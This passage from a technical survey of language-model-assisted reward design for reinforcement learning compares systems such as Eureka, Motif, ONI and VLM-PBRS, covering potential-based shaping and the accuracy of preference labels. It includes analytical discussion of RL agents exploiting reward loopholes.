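*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a misread field. The system infers reward code from expert trajectories, and an early version of its code for BabyAI used 3 for yellow. In MiniGrid, 3 is purple and yellow is 4, so a search for a yellow key would have found purple ones. The model corrected the number after seeing recorded states. Another of the published rewards lists doors as 3 and boxes as 8, whereas MiniGrid's standard numbers are 4 and 7. If the experiment used the standard numbering, that error remained through many rounds of improvement, perhaps because nothing in the test data for that reward depended on doors or boxes.

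The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* uses five levels instead. Its format validity and execution validity roughly match parsing and running. Semantic validity means the reward rises with real progress, which requires both correct reading and sensible ranking. Behavioural validity means an agent trained to maximise the reward does what the designer wanted. The review adds structural assurance, which covers guarantees such as policy invariance.

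Policy invariance is separate from whether the code reads the state correctly. Both faulty versions of `door_open` would leave DoorKey's best policies unchanged if the agent received only differences in potential, but a function that reads every field correctly can still change the task if the agent receives its score directly.

### Eureka and Text2Reward, the 2023 systems

Unlike BK-Code, most work on reward code has the model write a new reward for each task and does not use a potential function. Two systems from 2023, Eureka and Text2Reward, established this approach. Both mainly used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so their error rates are out of date, but researchers still borrow their methods and compare newer systems with them.

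*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a description of the task and the parts of the environment's source code that define its state and actions, but no existing reward. The model wrote 16 reward functions at a time. *Eureka* trained a separate agent with each one and selected the function whose agent did best on the task's own measure of success. The model then received that function, with a summary of how the values of its parts had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions, which might change a weight, replace a formula or add a new part.

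Writing many candidate functions is a simple way to protect against broken code. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 functions ran. If each function independently had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash would be about 1 in 65,000.

The summary of the parts also helped. When the model received only the task score, performance on a set of nine robot tasks fell by 28.6% on average. The final success rate alone would not reveal, for example, that one part of the reward stays constant throughout training and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. Revision also worked better than generating more first attempts. After two rounds of 16, the rewards were better than the best of 32 written in a single round.

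Eureka's best-known result is that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, for a total of 24 out of 29.

The comparison favored the experts in one respect, because the training settings had been chosen to suit their rewards. But Eureka could try far more candidates. One search trained 80 agents, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment. The review shows why this matters with an example. A method that tests 20 rewards for 10,000 steps each and then trains a final agent for 100,000 steps has used 300,000 steps, not just the final 100,000.

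Eureka's search would also work poorly on a task like a large DoorKey map if none of the first 16 agents reached the goal. Every candidate would then score zero, so the search would have no basis for choosing which one to improve.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, put more work into the prompt and less into the search. They described the environment as a set of Python classes with types and comments, and listed helper functions, such as ones for measuring distances. In some experiments they also included one verified reward function from a similar task. When generated code failed to run, they sent the error message back to the model, which reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

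On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, agents trained with the generated rewards learned about as well as, or better than, agents trained with expert rewards. Nearly all the code ran by then, so syntax and runtime errors cannot explain most of the shortfall on the other four tasks.

Xie and colleagues compared the code the model wrote with and without an example in the prompt. Without an example, the model tended to add up the rewards for approaching, grasping and lifting an object. With one, it more often used conditions to separate these stages, and agents usually learned better. But the example could also mislead the model, as in one door-opening task where the reward left out the movement of the door and agents learned less well.

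In another comparison, the generated code left out the final stage of the expert's reward, in which the robot steadies the door. Agents trained with the generated reward learned faster than those trained with the expert's, but they finished the task in a slightly different way. Faster learning can therefore mean that the reward has made the task easier.

Text2Reward also let people correct the reward after watching a video of the trained agent. In a task of stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first version of the reward was reasonably good. The improvement was smaller when the first version was poor.

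### Keeping and tuning the parts of a reward

Eureka rewrites the whole reward function in each round and can lose a part that worked. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a pool of modules, each a small function with a name and a description of its purpose. The reward is a weighted sum of modules from the pool. In each round, the language model proposes three revised pools, and the system trains an agent with each. It then merges the modules from the successful pools, or returns to the previous pool if all three do much worse than the best so far.

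The weights depend partly on the model's judgment and partly on the correlation between a module's reward and task performance during training. The correlation allows for a delay between the two, but it is still weak evidence that a module helps. If the agent improves for some other reason, the reward from a module that measures distance to the goal will usually rise too.

With about the same number of training runs as Eureka, MLREF beat the best competing average by 25.2% on seven Isaac Gym tasks and by 6.6% on ten tasks for two robot hands. It had the best score on only two of the ten two-handed tasks, but its large gains over Eureka on a few tasks outweighed its losses on others.

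Liu and colleagues also tested the system on three tasks with individual features removed. Without the pool, average performance fell to 73.2% of the full system's. When the model no longer analysed the task and the training results before changing anything, performance fell to 53.3%. On these tasks, the analysis seems to have mattered more than reusing what was in the pool, although results varied greatly between runs.

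Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tries to find the doubtful parts of a reward before training. The system, CoUR, has the model write several versions of each part and measures how similar they are, both as text and in meaning according to a neural network trained on code. The uncertainty of a part Rᵢ is

$$U(R_i) = 1 - \max\big(S_{\text{text}}(R_i),\ S_{\text{semantic}}(R_i)\big)$$

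where both similarity scores run up to 1. The model rewrites parts with high uncertainty. A standard search method, Bayesian optimisation, then tunes the weights and thresholds of each part separately, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next values.

Similarity is a poor measure of whether code reads the environment correctly. In the DoorKey example, the right and wrong checks for an open door differ by one character out of about 50. If text similarity is the share of matching characters, their uncertainty is only 0.02. A model that makes the same mistake every time would get an uncertainty of zero.

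CoUR's reported results are strong. On the nine Isaac Gym tasks, it scored 5.62 on a scale where expert rewards score 1, compared with 2.78 for Text2Reward and 2.66 for Eureka. On the 20 two-handed tasks, its success rate was 65.63%, compared with 56.87% for Text2Reward. In the ablations, tuning the parts of the reward separately improved the score by 12.4% over tuning the reward as a whole, and the uncertainty check reduced the number of training iterations by 20%. These effects are far too small to explain a doubled score on Isaac Gym, so the source of most of that advantage is unclear.

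### Asking only for a measure of progress

Language models are often better at identifying what matters in a task than at choosing exact numbers for it. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks the model only for a function that measures progress on one or more subtasks. The model writes this function from a one-sentence task description and a small library of helper functions. For DoorKey, the function could measure the distances to the key, the door and the goal.

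The system, ProgressCounts, divides the range of progress into bins and counts how often the agent has visited each one. For a bin b with c(b) visits, the agent receives a bonus proportional to 1/√c(b), in addition to the task's own reward. The bonus for the fourth visit is half the bonus for the first. An agent that has often picked up the key but rarely opened the door receives a larger bonus for opening the door than for picking up the key. The scale of the model's numbers has little effect, because the bonus depends only on the bin's visit count.

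On the 20 two-handed tasks, ProgressCounts had an average success rate of 0.59, 4% higher than Eureka's and 13% higher than that of expert-written rewards. It trained four agents per task and kept the best, while Eureka trained 80. Although Eureka trained twenty times as many agents, it used only five times as many environment steps, which Sarukkai and colleagues give as two billion in total, against 400 million for ProgressCounts.

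Both parts of the method were necessary. Agents did worse when they received the progress measure directly as a reward, and also when the counts used generic bins unrelated to the task.

### Inferring the code from expert trajectories

GRACE needs no task description. It starts with trajectories from an expert and a random agent, and asks the model for code that gives high values to the expert's successful states and low values to all other states. A program finds the states that the code scores incorrectly and returns them to the model, which revises the code, for up to 100 rounds. Most of the search needs no agent training because the program can test each version on the stored states.

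On 20 BabyAI tasks, eight expert and eight random trajectories per task were enough for the model's reward code to separate successful from unsuccessful states perfectly in new data. With eight expert trajectories and only one random one, accuracy was 95%. The expert trajectories came from a program that already solves BabyAI, and such trajectories may not exist for an environment that nobody has solved yet.

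Accurate classification did not always produce a useful reward for training. In a task that required opening the door that matched a key's colour, agents succeeded 35% of the time with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true one. But when the instruction identified a door by its location, agents succeeded every time with GRACE's reward and only 39% of the time with the true reward, which was sparse.

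Sometimes a reward was correct but gave the agent too little guidance. In a task with two doors, agents got stuck until Sapora and colleagues showed the model the reward at each step of an expert trajectory and asked it to make the values rise steadily. In other attempts at the same task, the code ignored the order in which the agent had to open the doors. An example of an agent opening them in the wrong order would fix this, but someone has to supply that example or let a trained agent produce it.

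### Which systems preserve policy invariance

Of the systems described here, only BK-Code has the guarantee. Eureka, Text2Reward, MLREF, CoUR and GRACE all train the agent on the generated score itself. An agent trained this way on the DoorKey function's score could stand in view of the goal and collect 0.25 per step. With γ = 0.99, 100 such steps are worth about 15.8, while reaching the goal is worth less than 1.

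Eureka would probably reject such a function, because it selects rewards by how well the agents actually do the task. This check is useful, but it only compares the candidates that the search tried. GRACE was designed for tasks whose reward is unknown, so there is no original reward whose best policies it could preserve.

ProgressCounts keeps the task's reward but adds a bonus that is not potential-based. The bonus for each bin fades with repeated visits, falling to 1% of its original size after 10,000. Before the bonus fades, an agent may still favor rarely visited bins over finishing the task.

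In many cases, the same code could serve as a potential function. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are potentials and w₁, w₂ and so on are fixed weights, their weighted sum is also a potential:

$$\sum_k w_k\big(\gamma\phi_k(s') - \phi_k(s)\big) = \gamma\sum_k w_k\phi_k(s') - \sum_k w_k\phi_k(s)$$

A designer could therefore take modules from MLREF or CoUR, add up their scores and reward the agent only for changes in the total. This works for modules that score the state or recent history, but not for a penalty on energy use, which depends on the action. If saving energy is part of the task, the penalty belongs in the task's own reward.

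Progress functions are especially easy to convert into potentials because they already estimate how far the agent has come. Sarukkai and colleagues found that progress worked poorly as a direct reward, but they did not test it as a potential, which would give the agent no extra reward for standing still at a high level of progress. According to *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, a system called PRM4RL combines progress functions from a language model with potential-based shaping.

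## Asking the model which of two situations is better

A scoring program needs observations that code can read, and the model that writes it has to choose exact numbers. Comparing two situations is easier. A language model might be bad at rating a NetHack screen on a scale from 0 to 1 but still correctly identify opening a door as better than bumping into a wall. Several systems therefore collect thousands of these comparisons and fit a scoring function to them.

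### Fitting scores to preference labels

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of states or short trajectories from the agent's experience.
2. Caption both members of each pair, or use images if the model can read them.
3. Ask the model which one is better, and store the answer as a preference label.
4. Train a neural network φ whose scores agree with the labels.

The last step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. Zhang and colleagues use it in this form, where τ⁰ and τ¹ are the two trajectories:

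$$P[\tau^1 \succ \tau^0] = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t \phi(s_t^1)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t \phi(s_t^0)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_t \phi(s_t^1)\big)}$$

This is the probability that τ¹ is the preferred trajectory, given the current scores. With y = 1 if the language model preferred τ¹ and y = 0 if it preferred τ⁰, training minimises the average of

$$L = -\big(y \log P[\tau^1 \succ \tau^0] + (1-y)\log P[\tau^0 \succ \tau^1]\big)$$

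Suppose the agent picks up the key in τ¹ and wanders along a wall in τ⁰, and the network's scores add up to 1.2 for τ¹ and 0.5 for τ⁰. The formula gives e^1.2 / (e^0.5 + e^1.2) = 0.668. If the language model preferred τ¹, the loss is −ln 0.668 = 0.403, and training reduces it by moving the two sums further apart. If the model preferred τ⁰, the loss is −ln 0.332 = 1.103, and training reduces it by raising the sum for τ⁰ relative to the sum for τ¹.

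These numbers depend only on the difference between the sums, 0.7. The labels therefore cannot determine whether all the scores should be shifted by a constant, although such a shift can change how fast an agent learns from the potential.

The size of the difference between two scores depends on how consistent the labels are. If the model compares similar pairs many times and picks the better trajectory 75% of the time, the best fit has a difference of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. At 60%, the difference is about 0.41, and at 50% it is zero. Scattered mistakes therefore bring the scores closer together without changing their order, while systematic mistakes, such as always preferring the longer caption, change the order. If the labels are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training needs some way to keep the scores from growing too large.

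### BK-Pref: preferences as background knowledge

Zhang and colleagues' version, BK-Pref, compares trajectories of five steps each. The equal length matters because the formula adds up scores, so a longer trajectory could get a higher total just by having more scores to add.

Sometimes the model declined to choose because it found both trajectories equally good. BK-Pref keeps these ties and adds a separate loss for them:

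$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\log P[\tau^1 \succ \tau^0] - \log P[\tau^0 \succ \tau^1]$$

The loss for a tie is lowest when both probabilities are one half, which happens when the two sums are equal. Sums of 1.2 and 0.5 give a loss of 1.506, compared with the minimum of 1.386, so training on a tie pulls the two sums together.

The scoring function is a small, single-layer Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Like BK-Code's programs, it takes recent observations and actions as input, along with the current state.

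Only the stored trajectories need captions. The trained network takes the agent's ordinary observations as input, including images, so BK-Pref also works in Crafter, where BK-Code does not. BK-Pref learned faster than the exploration baselines on most Crafter tasks, with a clear gain on making a wooden pickaxe. The learned score serves as a potential, as in BK-Code.

### Motif: half a million comparisons in NetHack

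*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) had already tried preference labels on a much harder game, NetHack. About 10% to 20% of NetHack's screens show a short text message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "It's a wall", which Motif uses as a caption.

Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs of messages from games played by ten agents, each trained for a billion steps to maximise the game's score. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 labelled the pairs. The researchers prompted it to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and then choose one or neither, with a hint to prefer killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. The results were nearly as good with a fifth to a quarter as many pairs, but collapsed with a few tens of thousands.

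Motif then adjusts the learned reward in two ways. It sets rewards below the median to zero, which removes some noise. It also divides the reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, so a second "The door opens." earns an eighth as much as the first. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that its actions did not let it handle.

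Klissarov and colleagues tested the reward on five tasks, with ten runs each:

| Task | Result with Motif |
|---|---|
| Maximise the game's score | Motif's reward alone led to a higher score than training on the score itself, and both together did better still |
| Reach dungeon level 2 | Faster learning than with RND, but a lower final success rate |
| Reach level 3 or level 4 | Clear progress, while agents with the task reward alone or with RND never succeeded |
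| Find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon | About 30% success with both rewards combined |

The agent that trained only on Motif's reward still benefited indirectly from the score, because the stored messages came from agents that had trained on the score.

### What the agents did with Motif's reward

The agents in the Oracle task almost never left the first level, so the result is less impressive than it looks. They had learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate and see monsters in random forms. If the agent avoided fighting the next monster and survived, the monster might eventually look like the Oracle, and the environment would record a success. Agents that trained only on the task reward never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that each led to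 sensible behaviour led to cheating when combined.

In a version of the task where success did not count during hallucination, Motif still found the Oracle sometimes, but less often. Rewording the original prompt without changing its meaning made the agent go down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. On the score task, the same rewording had no significant effect.

Motif adds its learned reward directly to the task reward, so it has no guarantee of policy invariance. The potential-based form would provide that guarantee, but it would not have ruled out the hallucination trick. The trick earns the task's own reward, and shaping that preserves the best policies does not remove loopholes in the task.

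Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, since this earns points, while agents with Motif's reward did so in about 33%, with wide variation between runs. Adding a sentence to the prompt could also steer behaviour. Asking for gold increased the amount collected by 106%, and asking for combat increased kills by 150% but also raised the reward for attacking the pet. Llama 2 also tended to prefer longer messages, which biased the labels.

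Motif's reward would not work as a potential as it stands, because its network reads only the current message, and messages disappear. If "The door opens." has a potential of 1 and a blank message has 0, then with γ = 0.99 the agent gains 0.99 when the door opens and loses 1 on the next step. These cancel after discounting, so the agent gets no net reward for opening the door. A potential needs to score a lasting condition, such as the door being open, or at least take recent events into account, as BK-Pref's Transformer does. On a BabyAI map 30 tiles across, Zhang and colleagues found that BK-Pref compared well with Motif, even though Motif had labels for the specific task and BK-Pref reused general ones.

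### ONI: labelling while the agent trains

Motif needs a large and varied dataset before training starts, which may be hard to get in a game with no dense score to train on. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that removes this requirement by labeling messages from the agent's own experience as it learns.

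The agent plays 480 copies of NetHack at once and collects about 32,000 steps per second, far more than a language model can label. ONI therefore runs the language model on a separate machine. The agent's program sends new messages to a queue and continues without waiting, and the labels update the reward when they arrive. Training runs at 80% to 95% of its original speed. Over two billion steps, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the observations. These labels are enough because the same messages appear often.

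Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn the answers into a reward:

- Retrieval stores a label of "helpful" or "unhelpful" for each message and looks it up when the message appears again. Messages without a label earn nothing.
- Classification trains a network on the same labels, so it can also judge messages that the language model has not seen.
- Ranking asks for preferences between pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model, as in Motif.

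Classification matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle, where it still did well. Retrieval did nearly as well. Ranking can distinguish a small success from a large one, but it brought no significant improvement over classification, so comparing pairs was unnecessary, at least in this setting. The tasks take place early in the game, where messages vary little, so a yes-or-no label may contain most of the useful information.

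Classification also needed fewer labels. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of them, retrieval got much worse and classification hardly changed.

Whether ranking worked depended on how ONI sampled the pairs. When ONI stored each distinct message once and sampled pairs evenly from about 70,000 messages, the agent failed to learn. When it stored every occurrence, so that common messages appeared in more pairs, the agent learned. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the blank message caused the failure. The agent sees this message constantly, so an error in its score affects a large share of the rewards, but it rarely appeared in the sampled pairs when it was stored only once.

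Like Motif, ONI adds its reward directly to the task's.

### VLM-PBRS: comparing images

Few environments provide text messages like NetHack's, and a robot arm's position is hard to describe in words. Müller and Kudenko avoid captions by using vision-language models, which accept both images and text. In their system, VLM-PBRS, a person supplies only a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer."

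The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without help. From then on, the system samples 20 pairs of images from the agent's experience every 4,000 steps. A single prompt asks the model to describe what the images have in common, explain how they differ with respect to the goal, and say which is better. A network r then learns from all the labels so far, again with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the potential is

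$$\phi(s) = 0.9 \times \sigma(r(s))$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This keeps even perfectly consistent labels from producing huge scores. A full run of a million steps uses about 5,000 labels. With five labels per batch in place of 20, the agents learned more slowly, but increasing the number to 40 made little difference.

The models were small enough to run on one graphics card. Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) labelled images from Meta-World, and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) labelled images from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with many distracting objects.

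To measure label quality, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from successful runs by expert policies. They asked the model to compare every pair in both orders, and each image with itself, for 10,000 comparisons per task. The correct answer was the image in which the object was closer to its goal position. If the object was equally close in both, the correct answer was the image in which the gripper was nearer to the object. A model that always chose the first image would score 49.5%, because neither choice counts as correct when an image is compared with itself.

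| Task | Model | Label accuracy | Share of answers preferring the second image | Learning with shaping, against the sparse reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | Ovis2 | 59.4% | 81% | Much faster, and faster than with a hand-written reward |
| Open window | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 94% | Faster |
| Open door | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 89% | Slightly better |
| Open drawer | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 93% | Slightly better |
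| Open microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | 40% | Faster, but less reliable than in Meta-World |
| Turn burner knob | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 41% | Faster, but less reliable than in Meta-World |
| Flip light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 56% | Faster, but less reliable than in Meta-World |

Accuracy did not reliably predict results across tasks. The agents quickly learned the button-pressing task, where accuracy was 59.4%. They took longer to learn the microwave task, where it was 75.3%, probably because the kitchen robot is harder to control.

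### Order bias can hide knowledge

The order of the two images should not affect which one the model chooses, but Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80% of the time on every task. VLM-PBRS samples its pairs in random order, so this bias mostly cancels out. If the model always picks the second image for a given pair, each image is labelled as better equally often, which brings their scores closer together. The bias makes the differences in potential between states smaller, but it does not favour the wrong states.

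It also makes the accuracy figures misleading. When the model picks the second image in both orders, one of its two answers is right, so the pair counts as 50% accurate. The published counts allow a rough correction. On the window task, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times. A consistent pair, in which the same image wins in both orders, includes exactly one such choice, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs were consistent. For the overall accuracy to reach 54.7%, the model must have been right on at least 90% of those pairs. On the button task, the same calculation gives at most 1,906 consistent pairs, with the model right on at least 76% of them.

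Ovis2 thus seems to have picked out the better image in a minority of pairs on these two tasks and to have chosen the second image by default in the rest. On the door and drawer tasks, its consistent answers were wrong more often than right. The images for each task came from only two trajectories, so these figures are rough.

VLM-PBRS asks about each pair only once. It could instead ask in both orders and discard the pair if the answers disagree. This would have doubled the number of calls and discarded at least 61% of the button pairs and 87% of the window pairs, but the remaining labels would have been much more accurate. Asking in both orders would not have helped with the drawer, where even the consistent answers were poor.

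### The same labels as a direct reward

RL-VLM-F, a 2024 system, also learns a score from a vision-language model's preferences between images, but it uses that score directly as the reward. In Müller and Kudenko's comparison, this direct reward interfered with learning on three of the five tasks. To make the comparison fair, they added the sparse task reward to RL-VLM-F's output and used the same prompts for both systems.

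The three failures were on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. The burner task failed even though its labels were fairly accurate, at 70.2%. On the window and microwave tasks, the two systems improved learning by similar amounts.

The original RL-VLM-F uses a second model call to turn the first answer into a label, which may produce better labels. The experiment therefore tests how to use labels that take little compute, and it doesn't show how well RL-VLM-F works at its best.

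### Knowledge or extra exploration?

Shaping slightly improved learning even on the door and drawer tasks, where the labels were no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko's test with entirely wrong labels was the extreme case of a larger experiment on how much label accuracy matters. On the door task, they replaced the vision-language model with a program that had the right answers but gave wrong ones at a chosen rate, and ran 20 agents at each level of accuracy.

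More accurate labels generally led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards, which is good evidence that the content of the labels matters. But agents with less accurate labels also eventually outperformed those with only the sparse reward, even when every label was wrong. A potential that favours moving away from the door handle contains no helpful knowledge about opening doors, so something other than the labels' content must have helped these agents.

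Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may make exploration more efficient even when it steers the agent the wrong way. One possible reason is that a positive potential subtracts a small amount from the reward at each step, 0.0045 for φ = 0.45 and γ = 0.99. Like initial Q-values that are too high, this loss can make untried actions look better than familiar ones, and it would do so whatever the labels were.

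Another, simpler explanation is that the agents differed in more than the shaping reward. Those with the sparse reward stored their last million steps of experience for training, while those with VLM-PBRS stored only 200,000, which may have helped or hurt them.

Three extra groups of agents would separate these effects:

- Agents with a potential from coin-flip labels, and everything else as in VLM-PBRS. Any advantage of the real labels over these would come from knowledge.
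- Agents with only the sparse reward and a store of 200,000 steps. Any advantage of the coin-flip labels over these would come from the shaping process itself.
- Agents with a constant potential of 0.45 except at endings. If these did as well as the coin-flip group, the small loss per step would be enough to explain the extra exploration.

Klissarov and colleagues ran a control of this type for Motif. It gave every message the same reward but still divided it by the number of times the message had appeared, so it rewarded variety without using the language model's preferences. Neither this control nor any of the novelty bonuses made meaningful progress on finding the Oracle, and none clearly improved the score. Llama 2's preferences therefore contributed something that a bonus for new messages did not.

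A comparison by Zheng and colleagues makes the size of that contribution less certain. They built a simplified version of Du and colleagues' ELLM that uses no large language model. It adds up standard vectors for the words in a message and rewards the agent when the total is similar to that of the goal description. With the same division for repeated messages, this method matched Motif and ONI or came close on the main NetHack tasks. Without the division, it never succeeded on the three tasks where they tested it. Much of the benefit on these tasks may therefore come from rewarding a variety of messages that share vocabulary with the goal.

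The word-matching method failed on more complicated instructions. Its agents behaved almost identically whether they were told to "collect gold but avoid combat" or the reverse, because both descriptions mention gold and monsters. ONI's agents followed the instructions. A language model's understanding seems to matter most when the goal depends on how the words fit together, and this can easily go unnoticed in experiments on simpler goals.

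### World Potential Model: judging progress from text

The labels in VLM-PBRS were often barely better than chance, but models can be far more accurate when the situation is described in words. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language and vision-language models on household tasks from ALFWorld and simple science experiments from ScienceWorld. Each model read records of two partly completed attempts at the same task and chose the attempt that had made more progress. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 98% and averaged 92.5%.

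The contrast with 48% to 75% on images has several possible causes. A text record can state that the agent has picked up the cup, while a model given a single image has to work out whether the gripper is touching a handle. Zhao and colleagues also removed pairs with equal progress and, in ALFWorld, pairs with nearly equal progress, whereas Müller and Kudenko included every pair. Some of the accurate models were also vision-language models, so vision alone does not explain the gap.

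Zhao and colleagues also turn such judgments into potentials without fitting a Bradley-Terry model. For each task, a language model reads the instructions and one successful attempt, then writes a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. For example, finding a cup might have a value of 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. During training, a model picks the milestone that best matches the agent's current situation, and that milestone's value becomes the potential. Picking the right milestone is harder than comparing two records. Accuracy averaged 74.7%, compared with 15% to 20% for random guessing.

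Unlike BK-Pref, the method needs someone to supply a successful attempt at every task, and it has to run the judging model throughout training. Each update uses 128 attempts of up to 30 actions, so the model may have to judge up to 3,840 situations per update.

Zhao and colleagues used the potentials to train three small language models as agents. In the comparison method, GRPO, the agent attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the more successful attempts. Adding the potentials raised the success rate in all six combinations of agent and environment, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The new method also gives each action its own credit, while their version of GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. The per-action credit and the successful example could each explain part of the gain, and the experiment had no control with meaningless potentials.

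The extra reward has the usual form γφ(s′) − φ(s), but the method does not preserve the best policies, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate the reward with γ = 0.99 but discount future rewards by 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. They chose different values deliberately, so that agents earn more for making progress early and keeping it. As a result, gains and losses no longer cancel. If the agent raises its potential from 0 to 0.25 and then undoes the step, it keeps 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.9405 × 0.25 ≈ 0.012. That is tiny compared with the reward of 10 for success, and with at most 30 actions the agent cannot repeat the loop many times. The same discounts would be riskier in a long task with a smaller reward.

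## Asking the model for goals and plans

A language model can name things the agent has not done yet, such as opening a door that has just come into view, whereas a preference label compares two situations the agent has already been in. Researchers can ask the model for a list of goals and reward the agent for getting close to any of them. They can also ask for a plan, which puts the goals or actions in order.

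### BK-Goal: a library of goals

The third method from Zhang and colleagues, BK-Goal, collects its goals before training. It captions trajectories from the stored dataset, asks the model to list every goal the agent might reach in each one, and saves the captions and goals together in a library. During training, it computes the potential in three steps:

1. Caption the agent's own history.
2. Find the three stored captions that are most similar to it, and take all the goals saved with them.
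3. Measure how similar the agent's history is to each of these goals, and use the highest value as the potential.

Both comparisons rely on a sentence encoder, a small neural network E that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two that have nothing in common. If τ is the caption of the agent's history and g₁, g₂ and so on are the retrieved goals, then

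$$\phi(s) = \max_i \frac{E(\tau)\cdot E(g_i)}{\lVert E(\tau)\rVert\,\lVert E(g_i)\rVert}$$

BK-Goal is the slowest of the three methods because its encoder has to run throughout training. Unlike BK-Code and BK-Pref, it also needs a captioner during training. With a captioner, it works even when the agent sees only images, as in Crafter.

The library doesn't record which goals the agent has already achieved. Suppose the agent has just picked up the key, and its history has a similarity of 0.8 to "pick up the yellow key". When it walks on, the library returns goals about doors, and the best match is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.8 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.305 for moving on, which cancels much of the reward it got for the key. This matters little if reaching the object is the whole task, as in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but it could be a handicap in DoorKey.

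### When similar wording passes for progress

Text similarity can also reward the wrong event. To see how, replace the encoder with a simple word count, in which the similarity of two texts is the number of words they share, divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. The goal is "pick up the yellow key", and the history contains the agent's last action and what it sees:

| History | Words shared with the goal | Similarity |
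|---|---|---|
| "You see a yellow key" | 2 | 2/√(5 × 5) = 0.40 |
| "pick up. You see a yellow key" | 4 | 4/√(5 × 7) ≈ 0.68 |
| "pick up. You carry a yellow key" | 4 | 4/√(5 × 7) ≈ 0.68 |

In the second row, the agent tried to pick up the key from too far away and failed. It still earns 0.99 × 0.68 − 0.40 ≈ 0.27, the same as for a successful attempt. The potential-based form limits the effect of this error, because the agent loses the reward when the failed attempt drops out of its history. A trained encoder should place "carry" closer to "pick up" than "see", but the difference may be small.

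Du and colleagues measured this kind of error with a real encoder. After each true achievement, they checked which goals matched the captions from the captioner they had trained for Crafter. When the agent chopped a tree, it was also very likely to get the reward for chopping grass. Such false matches were common between achievements that share a word, such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". The opposite error occurred when the agent chopped grass. The agent never got the reward, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling), while the goal named the action.

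### ELLM: new goals at every step

ELLM, a system by Du and colleagues, prompts a language model for goals while the agent trains. In Crafter, each prompt includes two worked examples, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, returns a short list of goals, such as "chop tree" and "attack cow". The agent's reward is the highest similarity between any of these goals and a caption of what it does next, provided that similarity exceeds a threshold.

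This reward is a plain bonus, so the agent could collect it repeatedly. ELLM prevents that by removing goals the agent has already achieved in the same episode. Without this rule, agents repeated a few easy goals and explored little else.

Du and colleagues made Crafter harder by replacing its all-purpose "do" action with combinations of a verb and a noun. The agent then had 260 possible actions, many of them absurd, such as drinking a furnace. They also sorted the model's suggestions by quality:

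| Type of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of goals rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and possible now | Chop a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Not possible now | Mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Senseless | Attack a plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Never possible in the game | Build a path | 5.0% | 0% |

The environment filters out most impossible goals because the agent cannot do what they require, but it does not filter out senseless ones. ELLM counts a goal as achieved if the agent tries the action in front of the right object, whether or not anything happens. As a result, nearly a third of the rewarded goals were useless.

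Even so, agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, roughly midway between the novelty-seeking agents and the one with hard-coded rewards. Some of the model's knowledge may have come from the researchers, since the two worked examples in the prompt already contained six of the ten sensible goals that earned rewards. Du and colleagues therefore tried a prompt with only two example goals, longer instructions and a hint that the game resembles Minecraft. The share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, but agents explored about as well as before. The worked examples were therefore not essential, and agents can still explore well when many suggestions are bad, as long as useful ones keep appearing.

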